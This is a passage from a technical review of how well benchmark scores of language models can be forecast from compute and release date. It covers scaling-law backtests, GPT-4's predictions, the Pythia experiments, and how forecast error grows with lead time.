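Average trends are less useful for judging how capable a model with a given amount of compute could become. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated a boundary that 98% of models should stay below. They used thousands of open-weight models from the same public leaderboard as Pimpale and colleagues, with the same six benchmarks. Most of these models are post-trained, meaning that someone trained an existing base model further, for example to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues assigned each one the compute of its base model.

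They chose the 98th percentile instead of the maximum because the maximum tends to rise with the number of models tested, and because a single odd result can distort it. For example, one model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on the reasoning puzzles of BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

The boundary has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

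where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ the floor and y₀ + L the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues estimated all four constants, including the ceiling, by minimising a smoothed version of pinball loss. For 10^24 FLOP, it gives 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on the science questions of GPQA.

To test whether the boundary lasts, they divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, and the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the curve on each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. They compared it with a constant that ignored compute, a separate constant for each band of compute, and a flexible rising curve called an I-spline. The table gives averages over the three tests and six benchmarks. Calibration error is the gap between the share of new models below the boundary and the 98% target.

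| Method | Pinball loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0062 | 3.6% |
| Constant for each band | 0.0050 | 2.8% |
| I-spline | 0.0049 | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 0.0049 | 2.2% |

The sigmoid was the best calibrated and about as good as the I-spline on pinball loss. Using compute reduced pinball loss by about a fifth compared with a single constant, but most of that gain came from using compute at all, since the separate constants did nearly as well as the curves.

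On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the 98% target. That margin is wide, because only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the boundary. An error of 2 points would mean that either no models exceeded it or twice as many did as expected.

More models than expected scored above the boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, especially in the earliest test. Post-training also raised scores furthest above those of the base models on these two benchmarks, whereas base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro. A likely explanation is that compute predicts scores reliably where post-training adds little, but poorly where developers are still finding better post-training methods.

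Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only at levels of compute that occurred in both periods, so their results concern the boundary's stability over time and do not show how well it extends to larger models. Each test period lasted only three months, so the forecasts did not reach far ahead.

Zhang and colleagues list the base models used at least ten times in each period. Among the new models counted in the list for early 2025, about 89% had a base model that was also on the previous quarter's list (a count made for this reference), so the test mostly measured whether people who fine-tuned the same base models got similar results a few months later. The early 2025 list also had only 17 base models, so more than a thousand models had at most 17 different values of compute.

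A harder test used about 2,400 models that had never been on the leaderboard, the latest from March 2026. They included families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, which appeared after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. On five of the six benchmarks, the old boundary was still above the new models' best scores. On MATH Level 5, several models from new families exceeded it, mainly at the high end of compute. This test covers a full year beyond the leaderboard data, but it is less strict than the rolling tests because a boundary that was too high would also pass. Most of the newly tested models were also far from the frontier, and the largest base model named in the count of families has 34 billion parameters.

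In a separate fit by model size, the estimated 98th percentile score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases may come from training on more text, which adds compute without adding parameters. But a forecast based on size alone would have been wrong by up to 91 percentage points.

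The stability of the other benchmarks may also depend on when the researchers looked. On an older version of the leaderboard, scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on a test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) jumped between the first two periods. By the third, all six benchmarks had saturated, and extra compute brought little or no gain on any except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. A rolling test would have shown large errors during the jump and almost none after saturation.

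The evidence is thinner for closed frontier models. Using models with known compute, the researchers found that scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose with compute and that a sigmoid fitted about as well as an I-spline. Scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, did not rise with compute. The researchers did not repeat the rolling tests on these models.

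### When nobody knows the compute

All these methods need compute figures. In Costa's sample, which is not a census, 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. All 35 open-weight models had one. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, because whether an estimate exists depends on the developer, the release date and whether the model is open.

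One response is to fit the curve to open models and apply it to closed ones, but this again assumes that developers are equally efficient. Mertens and colleagues could not establish whether they are. Their estimates suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all get more out of their compute than small developers do, but the errors are so large that none of the three differs clearly from zero.

Another response is to use outside estimates of training compute. The two bounds for PaLM-2 differ by a factor of 3.6. At 0.79 logits per order of magnitude, that difference changes the predicted score by about 11 percentage points in the middle of a benchmark's range. An error of that size in a new model's compute can hide a real forecast miss or create a false one.

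Even if developers fully disclosed training compute, it would not be enough to forecast the scores of reasoning models, which also use a lot of computation while they answer. Mertens and colleagues left ten such models, including OpenAI's o1, out of their main analysis because training compute understates the computation behind those models' scores. When the researchers added the models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

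## Scaling laws tested from small models to large ones

Compute predicts benchmark scores only weakly across developers because they train models differently. A developer forecasting its own next model can remove most of that variation by training a series of small models with the same data and methods. It then fits a curve to their results and extends the curve to the large model. Compute is most likely to predict benchmark scores well in this setting.

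### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known attempt, now mainly of historical interest, is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes predictions of loss and of success on programming problems.

For the loss, OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods and fitted

L = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C the training compute, b a negative exponent, and c the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The smaller models used about four orders of magnitude less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and reports that the final loss was very close to it.

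The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. Here the smaller models used about three orders of magnitude less compute. (The wording of the gap varies, but the abstract puts them at no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.) OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a given problem, and α and k are positive constants. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups according to how well the smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one shown in a graph, was very accurate. Four of the others were almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

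OpenAI's coding result covers only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because a model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, whose logarithm is infinite. This leaves out problems that small models cannot solve at all, which matter most to someone watching for new abilities. The average logarithm of the pass rates also does not determine the ordinary average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two problems at 30%, but the ordinary averages are 50% and 30%.

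Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test, because the company did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute and did not report the prediction errors as numbers. It registered the coding predictions before training ended, which protects against hindsight, but published them only together with the results. Readers therefore cannot tell whether it made other predictions that failed.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed one trend seen in earlier models. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even when the outcome suggests the opposite. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, so a curve fitted to their scores would have forecast a further decline.

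### A backtest on the Pythia models

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, ran a similar test on public models and measured how the error depended on the distance to the target. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They tested eight copies of each model saved during training, excluding a few abnormal ones, which gave them data across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They knew of no other public family with enough saved copies and known amounts of training text.

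Each model attempted 128 problems from the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 128 from MATH. The score was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. The researchers fitted

−log(pass@k) = E + C₀/C^α

where C is the training compute and E, C₀ and α are constants with a separate value for each k. This is OpenAI's formula with an added constant, E, for the part of the error that compute cannot remove.

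The target was the 12-billion-parameter model after training on 300 billion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The researchers used an expanding window, in which they repeatedly raised the compute limit for models included in the fit and predicted the same target each time.

On GSM8K, forecasts for one attempt and for 100 attempts became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute (roughly three years of growth at the frontier). Fits to only smaller models had larger errors and unstable constants. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within about one and a half orders of magnitude.

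Once the fit included models that close, the relative error for one or 100 attempts levelled off at about 10%. This error is in the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so its effect on the pass rate varies. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the range of pass rates that could be predicted with an error of up to 10% in either direction.

| True pass rate | Predictions within 10% |
|---|---|
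| 1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.7% to 6.7% |
| 50% | 47% to 54% |
| 90% | 89% to 91% |

This error is small compared with those of the forecasts in earlier sections if the score is in the middle of the range. For a task that a model rarely completes, it is large in relative terms, because a forecast of 1.6% is 60% higher than an actual success rate of 1%.

This measure makes small misses look large when the true success rate is near 100%. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the relative errors levelled off somewhere below 100%. If the true rate were 98%, an error of 100% would mean predicting 96% or 100%, a miss of two percentage points.

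The constant E limits the pass rate to at most e^(−E). For single attempts on GSM8K, the fit to all the Pythia models gives an E of about 2, or a ceiling of about 14%. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a second formula to the same results, with separate terms for the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Its largest E is 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2% (both ceilings were calculated for this report). GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, although it wrote out its reasoning and had seen some of the benchmark's training problems. At best, the fitted ceilings describe how far more compute could improve models trained with Pythia's recipe. They have little effect on forecasts for slightly more compute but largely determine forecasts for much more.

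Allowing more attempts removed this ceiling on GSM8K, with E falling to practically zero by about 100 attempts. The exponent α also rose, from 0.12 for one attempt to 0.38 for 10,000, so a tenfold increase in compute removed 58% of the remaining error instead of 24%. However, extra attempts did not extend the forecasts' range, because the fit needed models at least as close to the target as with one attempt.

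The formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens fitted the full set of models more closely than the compute formula did, but its forecasts of the target were hardly better. Its error was slightly lower for small k but not for larger k, and the models it fitted poorly were the most expensive ones. As with the time-horizon curves in the first section, a close fit to known results was a poor guide to which curve would forecast best.

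Schaeffer and colleagues relate the two formulas by proving that the compute formula describes models that split their compute optimally between parameters and tokens. Any other model has a larger reducible error than the formula gives. Suppose this error falls with the square root of both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. A model with ten times the optimal number of parameters and a tenth of the optimal number of tokens would then perform like an optimally split model trained with 11% of the compute. A developer who splits compute differently for the large model than for the small ones can therefore make a prediction error equivalent to an order of magnitude of compute, even if the underlying scaling law is right.

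A third formula replaces compute with the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution supplied with each problem. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other two, and slightly worse for large k. It seemed the most promising for long forecasts because, on GSM8K, its constants settled near their final values even when the fit used only models five orders of magnitude smaller than the target. However, it takes the target's own probabilities as input, so a forecaster would first have to predict those for a model that does not exist yet.

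This stability did not carry over to MATH, where the exponent in the reference-solution formula was stable over only two orders of magnitude and the one in the compute formula over three. Schaeffer and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the cause may be the difficulty of the problems or how much they resemble the training text. On MATH, E was also still about 0.45 after 10,000 attempts, which corresponds to a ceiling of 64%.

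The evidence comes from one model family and one target model, so the forecasts made under different caps are not independent tests. The target used only about a thousandth of the compute that outsiders estimate GPT-4 used. OpenAI's success over three orders of magnitude does not necessarily contradict the limit of two, because OpenAI excluded the hardest problems, grouped the rest by difficulty, and had designed its training methods to scale predictably. Schaeffer and colleagues leave it to future work to establish how much the selection and grouping helped.

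### Small models need careful tuning

Extrapolation errors may also come from the small models themselves. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

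A developer who tries only a few settings will therefore often get a poor small model and a good larger one. With four settings drawn at random, the chance that none is within that margin is 72% for the smallest model and 27% for the larger one (calculated for this reference). A curve fitted to the results would mix the effect of scale with luck in tuning.

Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 settings per scale, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%.

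Even well-tuned models supported only a short forecast. The successful test went from 34 to 268 million parameters, about one order of magnitude, which requires about 60 times more compute if text grows in proportion to parameters. When the researchers extended the curves further, fits to separate samples of 128 training runs at each of four scales diverged, mainly because the estimate of the irreducible loss varied greatly from sample to sample. None of the small models was close enough to that loss to pin it down.

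These tests covered only the loss. Lourie and colleagues argue that loss is enough to choose between model designs trained on the same data, but a forecaster also needs to know which abilities a model with a given loss will have.

### Averages against single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested both parts of the forecast, from compute to loss and from loss to benchmark results. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. For the second step they used

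error = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where the error is the share of wrong answers, L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the error drops below its starting level ε at an increasing rate.

They predicted the loss of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.7%, using experiments that took about 300 times less compute. To predict benchmark results, they used experiments that took only about 20 times less compute than the target model. They predicted both the average error on 17 tasks and the errors on individual tasks. The table gives the relative prediction errors for the largest model trained on each collection of text.

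| Task | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 80% | 26% | 82% |

Predictions for single tasks missed by up to 82%, while predictions for the average missed by less than 3%. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen's 2024 study of compute-based forecasts also found that aggregate scores were predictable but individual tasks were not.

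The miss of 0.05% was partly luck, as the other two collections show, and it depended on a single model with 1.4 billion parameters. When Gadre and colleagues removed that model from the second step, the miss rose to 10.64%. The largest model left in the fit had 411 million parameters and used about 280 times less compute than the target, whereas the removed model used 24 times less (calculated for this reference from the published sizes). The forecast therefore became much worse when the compute gap grew from about 1.4 to 2.4 orders of magnitude, which is consistent with the Pythia result.

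Averages are easier to predict partly because noise in the individual tasks cancels out. If the noise in 17 tasks were independent and equally large, the noise in their average would be about a quarter as large as in a single task. If the noise had a correlation of 0.2 between tasks, the average would still have about half as much noise as a single task.

Averaging also smooths out tasks that improve suddenly at different times. If ten tasks each go from 0% to 100% within a small range of compute, and the jumps are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the average score rises steadily by 20 points per order of magnitude. A straight line predicts that average well but doesn't show which task will jump next.

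Gadre and colleagues also chose tasks that suited the method. They kept the 17 tasks, out of 46, on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance. This is reasonable because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it means the small models had already begun to learn every task in the average.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 downstream tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough for a close linear fit after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, results got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

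Lourie and colleagues classified 39% of tasks as regular from the shape of each curve, using all the results. They did not hide the larger models, so the figure is not a forecasting success rate. A task whose scores rise suddenly counts as irregular, even though a sigmoid might fit it. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so many tasks may have looked irregular because the models had barely begun to learn them. The share of regular tasks could be higher for larger models on the same tasks.

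They also compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and another research group had both used, and three showed clearly different trends in the two sets of experiments, which is harder to explain by model size. On CommonsenseQA, scores in one set changed direction as models improved, while scores in the other followed a clean curve. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, one set of experiments showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

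The relationship between loss and benchmark score can even depend on which data is used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4 text. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the same change reversed which training data looked better. A developer who changes the training data between the small models and the large one therefore can't assume that the relationship will stay the same.

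### How multiple-choice scoring weakens the link

A model's probability of giving the right answer may rise steadily while its score does not. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how this problem arises in the calculation of multiple-choice scores, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

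The calculation starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer among all the text it could produce. The evaluator then rescales the probabilities of the listed options so that they add up to 100%. The model gets the point if the correct option has the highest probability.

For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the result at each step correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Only 40% did after the rescaling, and the correlations were weaker still for the final right-or-wrong score. The correlations weakened in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic checked.

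The wrong options cause the loss of predictability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It gets the point if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%. Forecasting the score therefore requires knowing how the probabilities of specific wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one. In the data, wrong answers tended to become more probable along with the right one as compute grew, but by very different amounts.

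Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong options affects the score only if one of them can overtake the right answer. Knowing the average probability of wrong answers is therefore not enough to predict the score. They also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, but it did not restore the link because it also depends on the wrong options.

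They propose forecasting the probability of every option on every question, but have not shown that this works. Their evidence, correlations among existing models, explains why single benchmarks are hard to forecast but does not measure how large the errors will be. It is consistent with Gadre and colleagues' accurate predictions of averages, because predicting an average over different tasks from nearby models is easier than predicting the score on each question.

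Tasks with written answers have no listed wrong options, but many require a series of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 80% to 90% increases the success rate from 1% to 12%, and raising it to 95% increases the success rate to 36%. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the task.

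### Does a task's last gain predict its next one?

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), Alyssa Vance tested a simpler forecast, that tasks which improved quickly between a small and a medium model would also improve quickly between the medium model and a large one, possibly because they were easy. She used published results for several Google and DeepMind models. For Gopher, she compared each task's gain from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters with its gain from there to 280 billion. The correlation across tasks was about zero, both on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on the subjects of MMLU. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion.

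Readers objected that the data were too noisy to show a pattern. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, the smaller models scored close to chance, and each comparison used only one series of models. Testing 60 tasks on the same three models does not provide 60 independent cases of progress.

Vance replied that noise should make the correlation negative, because the first gain is measured up to the medium model's score and the second from it. If that model scored 5 points too high on a task by chance, the first gain would look 5 points too large and the second 5 points too small. If all three scores varied only through noise of equal size, the correlation would be −0.5. She found a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, where chance dominated, but not in the main comparisons. Converting the Gopher scores to logits did not change the result.

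Her reply rules out pure noise, but one reader pointed out that it also implies some predictability. Noise lowers the correlation, so if the result is still zero, something else must be raising it. On a 100-question test with scores near 50%, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, which lowers the covariance between the two gains by 25 squared points. If the measured covariance were zero, the true gains would have a covariance of +25, so tasks that really improved faster in the first step would also tend to improve faster in the second (calculated for this reference). Vance had considered such a cancellation and thought it unlikely to be so exact in every comparison.

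Several readers suggested S-curves as another explanation. A task on the steep part of its curve between the first two models may have levelled off by the third, while another may only start to improve then. If such rises are short compared with the gaps between models, past gains are little help in predicting future ones, even if every curve is smooth. Going from 7 to 280 billion parameters is a 40-fold step, which could easily skip most of a rise. A developer with many models between those sizes could see a pattern that is hidden from an outsider with only three published models.

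The dispute remained open. One reader reanalysed the Gopher results using the logarithm of the error and found a closer relationship, especially among the smaller models. He conceded that logarithms might have magnified the noise, and Vance asked how much the result depended on one outlier. In any case, her finding concerns differences between tasks. Tasks could gain an average of 10 points at every step, as a trend line would predict, even if a task's last gain did not help predict whether its next one would be above or below that average.

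### Curves with breaks

A sigmoid bends in a fixed way and can only rise or only fall, so it cannot describe a task like Hindsight Neglect. The main alternative is a power law whose slope changes at one or more points, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* in 2022. With one break, it has the form

y = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error and a its limiting value if the error keeps falling. The break lies at compute d. On logarithmic axes, the part of the error above a has a slope of −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The constant f controls how gradual the change is, with small values giving a sharp bend. Further breaks each add another factor of the same kind, so the curve can fall, rise and fall again.

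Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to results at smaller scales and tested its predictions against results at larger scales. They reported that it extrapolated considerably more accurately than simpler formulas across a large and varied set of vision and language tasks.

The drawback is that the formula has more constants to fit. It needs six for one break and three more for each further break, whereas a sigmoid with a fixed ceiling needs two. Most of the frontier series in earlier sections are too short to determine six constants, so the formula suits a developer with dozens of small models better than a forecaster with a handful of public scores.

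It also cannot reveal a sharp break that lies beyond the data. Suppose c₁ is 0.5 and a is zero. One order of magnitude before the break, the last factor lowers the error by about 5% if f is 1, which careful measurements might detect, but by only one part in a million if f is 0.2 (both figures calculated for this reference). Lourie and colleagues likewise note that when performance suddenly improves or reverses, the function that describes the small models does not apply to the large ones, so a forecaster cannot extrapolate from one to the other. For Hindsight Neglect, a broken power law could describe both the decline and the recovery, but the results that located the break came from GPT-4 itself.

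## How error grows with lead time

The tests in earlier sections used different methods, benchmarks and lead times, so their errors are hard to compare directly. Extrapolation errors have several causes. Scores are noisy, so a fit to only a few of them has an uncertain slope. A given error in the slope also produces a larger error in the predicted score where the curve is steep than where it is flat. Finally, developers sometimes change how they build models, which changes the pace of improvement.

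### Noise and an uncertain slope

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how forecast errors grow for technologies whose costs fall exponentially. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, or average change per step, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. For a benchmark, y could be the logit of the frontier score. Each shock is permanent, so progress after an unusually good year continues from the higher level. A straight line fitted through all the data treats such shocks as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

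To forecast t steps ahead, they start from the latest value and add t times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m changes. The result can be wrong for two reasons. The t future shocks accumulate, and if they are independent, their variances add up to tK². The estimated drift is also an average of m noisy changes, so it has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by t, which multiplies its variance by t². Together these give

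mean squared error = K²(t + t²/m)

With m = 5, the squared error is 1.2K² at one step, 10K² at five and 30K² at ten. Its square root, the typical error, is about 2.9 times as large at five steps as at one, and 5 times as large at ten. The two terms are equal when t = m. When the lead time is longer than the period the data cover, most of the error comes from the slope, and the error grows almost in proportion to lead time.

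A forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes, so the error range must be wider. By the usual statistical tables, a 95% range extends about 2 standard errors each way if K is known, but 2.8 if K is estimated from five past changes. A benchmark with four scores has only three changes, so its range extends 4.3 standard errors each way.

Even a large dataset leaves the slope uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that their capability score grows by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. After three years, projections from the two ends of that interval differ by 0.66 units, which is over 60% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This range reflects only uncertainty about the growth rate and assumes that the rate stays constant.

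### Forecasts of other technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. They used five past yearly changes in cost at a time to predict every later year up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Many of these overlapped, so the researchers compared the errors with those of similarly overlapping forecasts made on simulated cost histories.

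Errors grew with lead time at about the rate the formula predicts, but squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, so the typical error was about 1.4 times as large. The formula assumes independent shocks, but a year of fast improvement tended to be followed by another. This may be partly because many yearly figures are averages over the year. There was also evidence that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at lead times beyond 11 years.

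Forecast errors shrank as the length of the history used, m, rose from 4 to 16, about as much as they should if each technology keeps a steady pace. Some technologies changed pace, but not often or sharply enough to ruin the forecasts overall. AI has been less steady, and Ho and colleagues' forecast became worse when they added older data.

Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies with hindsight, which favoured the method. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive.

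Faster progress was also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. This relation helps estimate errors in dates, because dividing an error in y by the drift gives an error in steps. If K is 0.8 times the drift and m is 5, the typical date error is about 2.5 steps for a level expected in five steps and 4.4 for one expected in ten (calculated for this reference, ignoring the correlation between shocks). The date error grows with lead time, but as a share of lead time it falls from about half to 44%.

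Date errors are also lopsided, because a score that grows more slowly than estimated shifts the date more than one that grows faster by the same amount. If a score has to rise by 2 logits and the estimated rate is 0.5 logits a quarter, the forecast is one year. At a true rate of 0.7 it would take about nine months, and at 0.3 it would take 20. Pimpale and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their agent forecasts. They expected the best scaffolds to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% range from five months earlier to 18 months later.

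Agreement between two forecasting methods may be weak evidence that either is accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, the two errors had the same sign and a similar size. Training compute also tends to rise with release date, so a benchmark forecaster may gain little extra evidence from getting the same answer with both.

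### Why benchmark scores may break the formula

Unlike a cost, which can rise or fall, a frontier score never falls and often jumps, so its changes do not follow the bell curve that the formula assumes. Minerva, for example, raised the MATH record from 7% to 50.3%, a gain of 2.6 logits in a day. Models also arrive at irregular intervals, but the formula assumes equal time steps.

The noise in logits also changes along the curve. On a test of 100 questions, sampling error is about 0.2 logits at a score of 50% but 0.7 at 2%. This error doesn't persist from one score to the next, but a forecast that starts from the latest score carries it forward. If that score is 0.7 logits too high by chance, a forecast five steps ahead with m = 5 will be 1.4 too high, because the error raises both the starting point and the estimated drift. Near the top, a ceiling below 100% makes the logits level off, so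 the drift isn't constant either.

The tasks may also change. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied this by using a model's score on older test questions to predict the same model's score on newer ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the age of the older score rose from 1 month to 12. Across 19 open models and ten other datasets, errors rose smoothly between 1 and 48 months, and the largest errors grew most.

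These results matter when someone uses a benchmark forecast to predict how well future models will do on the work of that time. They do not measure frontier progress, because no model improved. Thomas and colleagues also found that predicting from the most recent score alone, instead of the average of all past scores, cut the average error by about a third for yearly data and a fifth for monthly data.

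### The position on the curve

The table below, calculated for this reference, converts the formula's errors from logits to percentage points for an invented benchmark that gains 0.5 logits a quarter. It assumes noise of 0.4 logits a quarter, the value Farmer and Lafond's relation would give for this drift, although nobody has shown that the relation holds for benchmarks. The forecasts use five past changes, and each cell shows the central forecast and a range that should contain about two-thirds of results.

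| Score at cutoff | 3 months ahead | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% (5–12%) | 28% (12–53%) | 74% (32–95%) |
| 40% | 52% (42–63%) | 83% (63–93%) | 97% (85–99.6%) |
| 90% | 94% (91–96%) | 98% (96–99.5%) | 99.8% (98.8–99.97%) |

Uncertainty grows at the same rate in every row when measured in logits, but in percentage points the change depends on the starting score. For a benchmark that starts at 5%, the range widens ninefold over two years. For one that starts at 40%, the range widens and then narrows as the score approaches the ceiling. For one that starts at 90%, it narrows throughout.

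The narrow ranges in the last row depend on an assumed ceiling of 100%. If faulty questions limit scores to 93%, the two-year forecast is 7 points too high and its whole range is above 93%.

### When developers change how they build models

None of these ranges allows for a change of pace. If progress on the invented benchmark doubles to 1 logit a quarter just after the cutoff, the forecast will be 2 logits too low after a year and 4 after two years, both about twice the typical error from noise and slope. More history reduces the ordinary uncertainty about the slope, but it does not reduce this error. It also delays the correction, because an average of the last five changes fully reflects the new pace only after five quarters.

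The acceleration in 2024 was close to this size. Pimpale and colleagues warned in early 2025 that progress might be faster than they forecast, because they had fitted almost all their curves to models from before the shift to reasoning models.

One acceleration is too little evidence to estimate how often such changes happen. As an illustration, if they came at random, once every three years on average, the chance of at least one would be 15% within six months, 28% within a year and 49% within two years. A forecaster could allow for this chance in a range, but would have to assume its size rather than estimate it from past scores.

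### How far ahead the tests reach

The table collects the main tests from this and earlier sections. "Advance" marks forecasts made before the results existed, and "own" marks a calculation made for this reference.

| Source | Kind | Method and data | Longest lead time | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues | Backtest | Six routes from date or compute; 38 open-weight models | A few months | RMSE 0.082 to 0.197 |
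| Zhang and colleagues | Backtest | Upper boundary by compute; thousands of open-weight models | One quarter, within compute levels already seen | Coverage off by 2.2 points on average |
| Ho and colleagues | Backtest | Straight line through a capability score | 1 year | Too low |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Backtest | Scaling law; Pythia models on GSM8K | Several orders of magnitude | About 10% (in the negative log pass rate) within 2 orders; unreliable beyond |
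| Gadre and colleagues | Backtest | Compute to loss to task error; 104 small models | 2.4 orders of magnitude | Average of 17 tasks: under 3% at 1.4 orders, 11% at 2.4; single tasks: up to 82% at 1.4 |
| OpenAI | Advance | Scaling law; GPT-4 on HumanEval | 3 orders of magnitude | Small on most problem groups; no figures |
| Finnveden | Advance | Sigmoids from GPT-3 results; checked on PaLM | 1 order of magnitude, 16 months | On trend on average, judged from graphs |
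| Steinhardt | Advance | Contest forecasts for MMLU and MATH | 10 months | 10 and 38 points too low |
| Epoch AI | Advance | Survey of 421 people; four benchmarks | 1 year | 10 points on average |
| ARC-AGI-2 series | Own | Sigmoid by date | 1 year | 12 points on average, 35 at worst |

The errors are in different units, so the last column does not rank the methods. No test by date extends beyond 16 months, and the systematic backtests by Pimpale and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues mostly covered a few months. Most tests by compute cover one to two orders of magnitude. Two went clearly further, but OpenAI reported no error figures for its test, and Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasts became unreliable.

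The table leaves out Lourie and colleagues' finding that only 39% of tasks improved regularly, because it did not come from a forecasting test.

### Converting compute into time

Two orders of magnitude of compute sound like a long lead time. The time they take depends on how fast compute grows:

years = ln(100)/ln(g)

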